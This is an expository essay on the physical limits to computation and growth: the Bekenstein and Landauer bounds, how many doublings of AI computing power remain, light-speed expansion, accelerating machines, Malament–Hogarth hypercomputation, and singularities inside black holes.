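The Bekenstein bound, named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, limits how much information fits in a region of radius R that contains energy E:

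I = 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits

where c is the speed of light. For one kilogram within a radius of five centimetres, the bound is about 10⁴² bits. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram in a one-litre volume could actually store about 2 × 10³¹ bits, and only if all its matter turned into radiation at 590 million kelvin. He compares such a memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Compressing the kilogram into a black hole would reduce its memory to 4 × 10¹⁶ bits, because the bound falls with the radius.

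Finite memory makes infinite speed much less useful. A machine with I bits has 2^I possible states. If it follows fixed rules and gets no new input, it must return to an earlier state after at most 2^I steps, and from then on it only repeats itself.

Computers also produce heat. Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least

k_B T ln 2

of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, draws about 700 watts and uses over 100 million times as much energy for one operation on eight-bit numbers.

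Landauer's principle applies only to erasing bits, and Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can avoid erasing them by using reversible steps. But computers make errors, and correcting them means erasing bits. Lloyd calculates that his one-kilogram computer, running at full speed with one error in every ten billion operations, would need a power supply of 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the output of the Sun.

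### How many doublings are left

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to roughly 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips by how many eight-bit operations they can perform each second. The H100's rating in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* is equivalent to about 2 × 10¹⁵, so the total was about 4 × 10²² operations a second. This leaves out phones, laptops and ordinary servers, but even if including them doubled the total, that would use up only one doubling.

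If the Earth's entire mass of 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms became energy for computing, Lloyd's limit would be about 3 × 10⁷⁵ operations a second. That is 8 × 10⁵² times the present total, or 176 doublings. According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, the computing power of all AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The table shows how long growth could continue at that pace under this limit and three lower ones. The first two rows assume that each operation erases one bit at 300 kelvin.

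| Limit | Operations a second | Doublings left | Years, at seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer's heat, using all the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 6 × 10³⁷ | 50 | 29 |
| Landauer's heat, using the Sun's whole output | 10⁴⁷ | 81 | 47 |
| Ordinary matter with the mass of the Earth | 6 × 10⁶⁴ | 140 | 82 |
| The Earth's whole mass as energy | 3 × 10⁷⁵ | 176 | 103 |

An eight-bit operation consists of many elementary ones. If it takes 1,000 of them and each erases a bit, every number of doublings in the table falls by ten. The stricter gravitational limit could remove up to 30 more doublings from the last row. Even so, the lowest limit in the table would allow about a trillion times the present computing power.

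Accelerating growth would reach the same limits much sooner. If the first doubling took seven months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, computing power would become infinite after 70 months. It would pass the sunlight limit less than two weeks before that date, and the limit for the Earth's whole mass less than two seconds before. Nobody could build chips that fast, so the acceleration would end long before the energy ran out.

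### Growth at the speed of light

People could send machines to collect matter and energy from other stars, but the machines can't travel faster than light. After a time t they can have reached at most a sphere of radius ct, with volume

(4/3)π(ct)³

If matter has the same average density everywhere, the resources within reach grow with the cube of time. Ord calls growth beyond the solar system "slow and cubic". The growth rate is 3/t, which is 3% a year after a century and 0.3% a year after a thousand years. There are about four stars per thousand cubic light-years near the Sun, so the machines could have reached at most about 17,000 stars after 100 years and eight times as many after 200.

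Exponential growth would soon need more than this. The ordinary matter in the observable universe has about 2.5 × 10²⁸ times the mass of the Earth, enough for only 94 more doublings. At seven months each, these would take 55 years, but by then the machines could have spread no more than 55 light-years from where they started.

The expansion of the universe doesn't raise these limits. *Computational capacity of the universe* points out that the energy of the matter in a region that expands with the universe stays constant, so the region's maximum computing speed stays constant too. Over billions of years, the expansion also carries distant galaxies out of reach.

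### Accelerating machines

The speed of light also limits how quickly the parts of a computer can work together. Light takes 43 milliseconds to cross the Earth, so a round of improvement that involves every part of an Earth-sized computer must take at least that long. To fit infinitely many such rounds into a finite time, a computer would have to keep shrinking.

An accelerating machine is an imaginary computer that does each step in half the time of the one before. If the first step takes one second, it completes infinitely many steps in two seconds. Tao's fluid machine and Xia's five bodies behave much like this, but in equations that have no minimum length or maximum speed.

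In a real machine, a signal has to cross the working parts during each step. After the step time has been halved 61 times, light can travel only about the width of an atom in one step. Each halving also doubles the minimum energy for a step and shrinks the space that can hold it. By a rough calculation, a machine as wide as light can travel in one step, containing only the minimum energy for one operation, would collapse into a black hole after about 143 halvings.

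The steps would then last about 10⁻⁴³ seconds. This is close to the Planck time, 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds. At that scale both quantum effects and gravity matter, and physicists have no established theory that combines them. The machine would have run for almost exactly two seconds and completed only about 143 steps, few enough for a person to do by hand in an afternoon.

### Watching an endless computation

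Another proposal keeps the computer running at ordinary speed and uses gravity to make time pass differently for the computer and an observer. *Some Thoughts on Hypercomputation* (2009) describes a Malament–Hogarth spacetime, in which an object's infinitely long history can lie in the past of a single event. A computer with such a history can run forever, while an observer reaches the event in a finite time by their own clock.

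For example, the computer could test Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. It would check each even number in turn and send a signal if it found an exception. If no signal has arrived by the time the observer reaches the event, the conjecture is true.

The philosopher Mark Hogarth proved that such spacetimes are possible in general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) recounts. One example is the Kerr black hole, the standard solution for a rotating black hole. The computer stays outside while the observer falls in. The observer could receive everything the computer ever sends before reaching a second horizon inside the first.

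The computer's speed never becomes infinite, and on its own clock it never finishes. Only the observer's clock shows its total number of operations passing every finite value by a finite date. The computer also needs an endless supply of energy and unlimited memory to store ever larger numbers. The black hole must also last forever, although quantum theory predicts that black holes slowly evaporate. According to the survey, researchers have answered many of the objections based on quantum effects, but the details depend on whether the universe is expanding.

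The signals themselves are a problem because an endless series of them reaches the observer in a finite time, so they arrive at ever higher frequencies and energies. Etesi and Németi call this the infinite blueshift effect in *Non-Turing computations via Malament–Hogarth space-times*. If each day's signals arrived in half the time of the previous day's, a single photon of visible light sent after 100 days would hit the observer with the energy of about 100 tons of TNT.

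Stray starlight would gain energy in the same way. That energy would curve the space around it and might destroy the inner horizon before the observer reached it. *Note on a reformulation of the strong cosmic censor conjecture* leaves the stability of Malament–Hogarth spacetimes to future work.

In most models of spacetime, a complete description of space at one moment determines everything that happens later. Etesi and Németi note that no such description exists in a Malament–Hogarth spacetime. Conversely, *A proof of the Geroch-Horowitz-Penrose formulation of the strong cosmic censor conjecture* (2012) shows that every spacetime without such a description is of the Malament–Hogarth kind in a generalised sense. Roger Penrose's strong cosmic censorship conjecture is, roughly, that physically realistic spacetimes always have such a description. If it is right, nature contains no Malament–Hogarth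 spacetimes.

### Infinite curvature inside black holes

The best candidate for a literal singularity is at the centre of a black hole. Consider an object that starts at rest far away and falls straight into a black hole that doesn't rotate. Gravity pulls harder on its near end than on its far end, which stretches it. According to general relativity, the difference in acceleration per metre of length is

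s = 4/(9τ²)

where τ is the time left, on the object's own clock, before it reaches the centre. This stretching measures the curvature of spacetime. It grows at the speed 3s^(3/2), so its growth is hyperbolic with a power of 1.5. If the black hole has the mass of the Sun, s becomes infinite 6.6 microseconds after the object crosses the event horizon.

If general relativity were exactly right, a quantity that the object could in principle measure would pass every finite value by a finite date. Rendall explains in *The nature of spacetime singularities* that a singularity can't be a point of spacetime, because the structure of spacetime would not be defined there. No event at the centre would therefore have infinite curvature, but a literal singularity doesn't require such an event.

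Physicists at first hoped the infinity came from assuming that a collapsing star is perfectly round. *Spacetimes with Singularities* (2011) describes how Penrose and Stephen Hawking ended that hope in the 1960s and 1970s by proving that singularities occur under very general conditions. Their theorems establish that some paths through spacetime end after a finite time, but don't show in general that the curvature becomes infinite along those paths.

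Most physicists still don't believe in the infinity, because general relativity leaves out quantum effects. These should become important when τ is about the Planck time, if not earlier. The curvature would then be about 10⁷⁶ times as large as at the horizon of a black hole with the Sun's mass, and no observation has tested the theory at anything close to that curvature. *Where Does General Relativity Break Down?* (2022) argues that even someone who thinks the theory is approximately true should not infer that truly singular behaviour is possible. Physicists generally expect a quantum theory of gravity to replace general relativity in such conditions, much as a description of individual molecules replaces the equations for a smooth fluid when a drop of water breaks off.

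Romero (2012), in *Adversus singularitates*, argues that singularities are defects in certain solutions of Einstein's equations, not things that exist in the world. He quotes the physicist Peter Bergmann's remark that a theory with unavoidable singularities "carries within itself the seeds of its own destruction". Rendall, by contrast, thinks a singularity only marks the limit of where a theory applies and doesn't make the theory bad.

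Those who hold the opposing view take the theorems more literally. In a 2007 book, the physicist Pankaj Joshi called singularities a general feature of relativity and wrote that similar theories of gravity have them too. *Spacetime singularities and incompleteness* (2026) says a casual reader could easily take him to mean that singularities are physical objects, and disputes that the theorems show they are.

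Others accept that singularities are a problem but doubt that quantum gravity is the answer. *Spacetimes with Singularities* presents a research programme that treats the problem as purely geometric. *Spacetime singularities and a novel formulation of indeterminism* (2021) argues that singularities are a sign that the theory leaves some of what happens undetermined. *Four Attitudes Towards Singularities in the Search for a Theory of Quantum Gravity* (Crowther and De Haro, 2021) distinguishes four attitudes among physicists. Two call for removing singularities, but only one suggests that this requires a quantum theory of gravity.

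The majority view seems better, because predicting the infinity requires trusting general relativity far beyond the conditions in which it has been tested. This is still a judgement, since physicists have no established theory of what happens instead. Direct observation is unlikely to settle the matter for ordinary black holes, because according to general relativity, someone who fell in could watch the curvature rise but could not send the result back out.
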